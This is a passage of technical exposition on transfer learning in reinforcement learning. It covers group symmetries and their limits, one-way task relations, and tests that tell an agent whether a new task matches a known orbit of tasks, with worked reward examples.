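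Irreversible actions are a problem for world models that describe the agent's own moves by a group, such as that of Delliaux and colleagues, unless the models leave part of the state outside the group. They need not be a problem for transfer between tasks. Entering an end cell of the corridor is irreversible because it ends the episode, but reflection still maps the corridor with a reward on the left exactly onto the one with a reward on the right. The group requires the reflection to have an inverse, but not the agent's step.

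Relations between tasks can also be one-way. In *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto give an example with three coloured blocks, in which blue blocks stick to blue ones and green blocks to green ones. Moving a blue or green block to a target may require any of four abstract models, depending on the colours of the other two blocks. Moving a red or yellow block requires only two of these four. Policies that cover the green block therefore also cover the red block, but not the other way round. A group can't represent this, because if a group element maps one task to another, its inverse maps the second back to the first.

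### Noticing that nothing known fits

Before an agent reuses anything, it should check whether the new task belongs to an orbit it knows. It can do this with any quantity that is the same for all tasks in an orbit. In the navigation task, the reward at the origin is −1 for every goal on the unit circle. A goal at (1.2, 0) gives a reward of −1.44 at the origin, so no rotation can map this task to one with a goal on the unit circle.

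A measurement elsewhere may mislead the agent. At (0.5, 0) the reward for this goal is −0.49, which also fits a goal on the circle about 41 degrees above or below the axis. An agent that measured only there would find a rotation that fits perfectly and go to the wrong place. A second measurement at (0, 0.5) gives −1.69, whereas those two goals would give about −0.60 and −1.90, so neither fits. In general, the agent should choose the group element with one part of its data and check it on another. If even the best element has a much larger error on the second part than the training tasks had, the task is probably outside the orbit. A small error is weaker evidence that the task is in the orbit, because the task may still differ in places the agent has not visited.

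COVERS checks only how a task looks at the start. Its threshold can catch a new kind of object, but a familiar-looking drawer with a jammed rail would get the usual policy. Wolfe and Barto's agent compares behaviour instead. It keeps a library of abstract models and runs partition refinement on the new process and the library together. If the new process ends up in the same blocks as a stored model, the agent can reuse that model's policies. Otherwise, it adds a new model to the library. This check covers every state, but partition refinement needs a complete model and exact equality.

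Both methods either accept a new task as familiar or reject it. Wrongly rejecting a task wastes trials on relearning it, while wrongly accepting one can produce a policy that fails, perhaps dangerously on a real robot. An agent can instead give the old solution a weight that falls as that solution's errors in the new task grow, as Chen and colleagues do with their two Q-functions. But the agent has to practise in the new task to measure those errors, so the transfer is no longer zero-shot.
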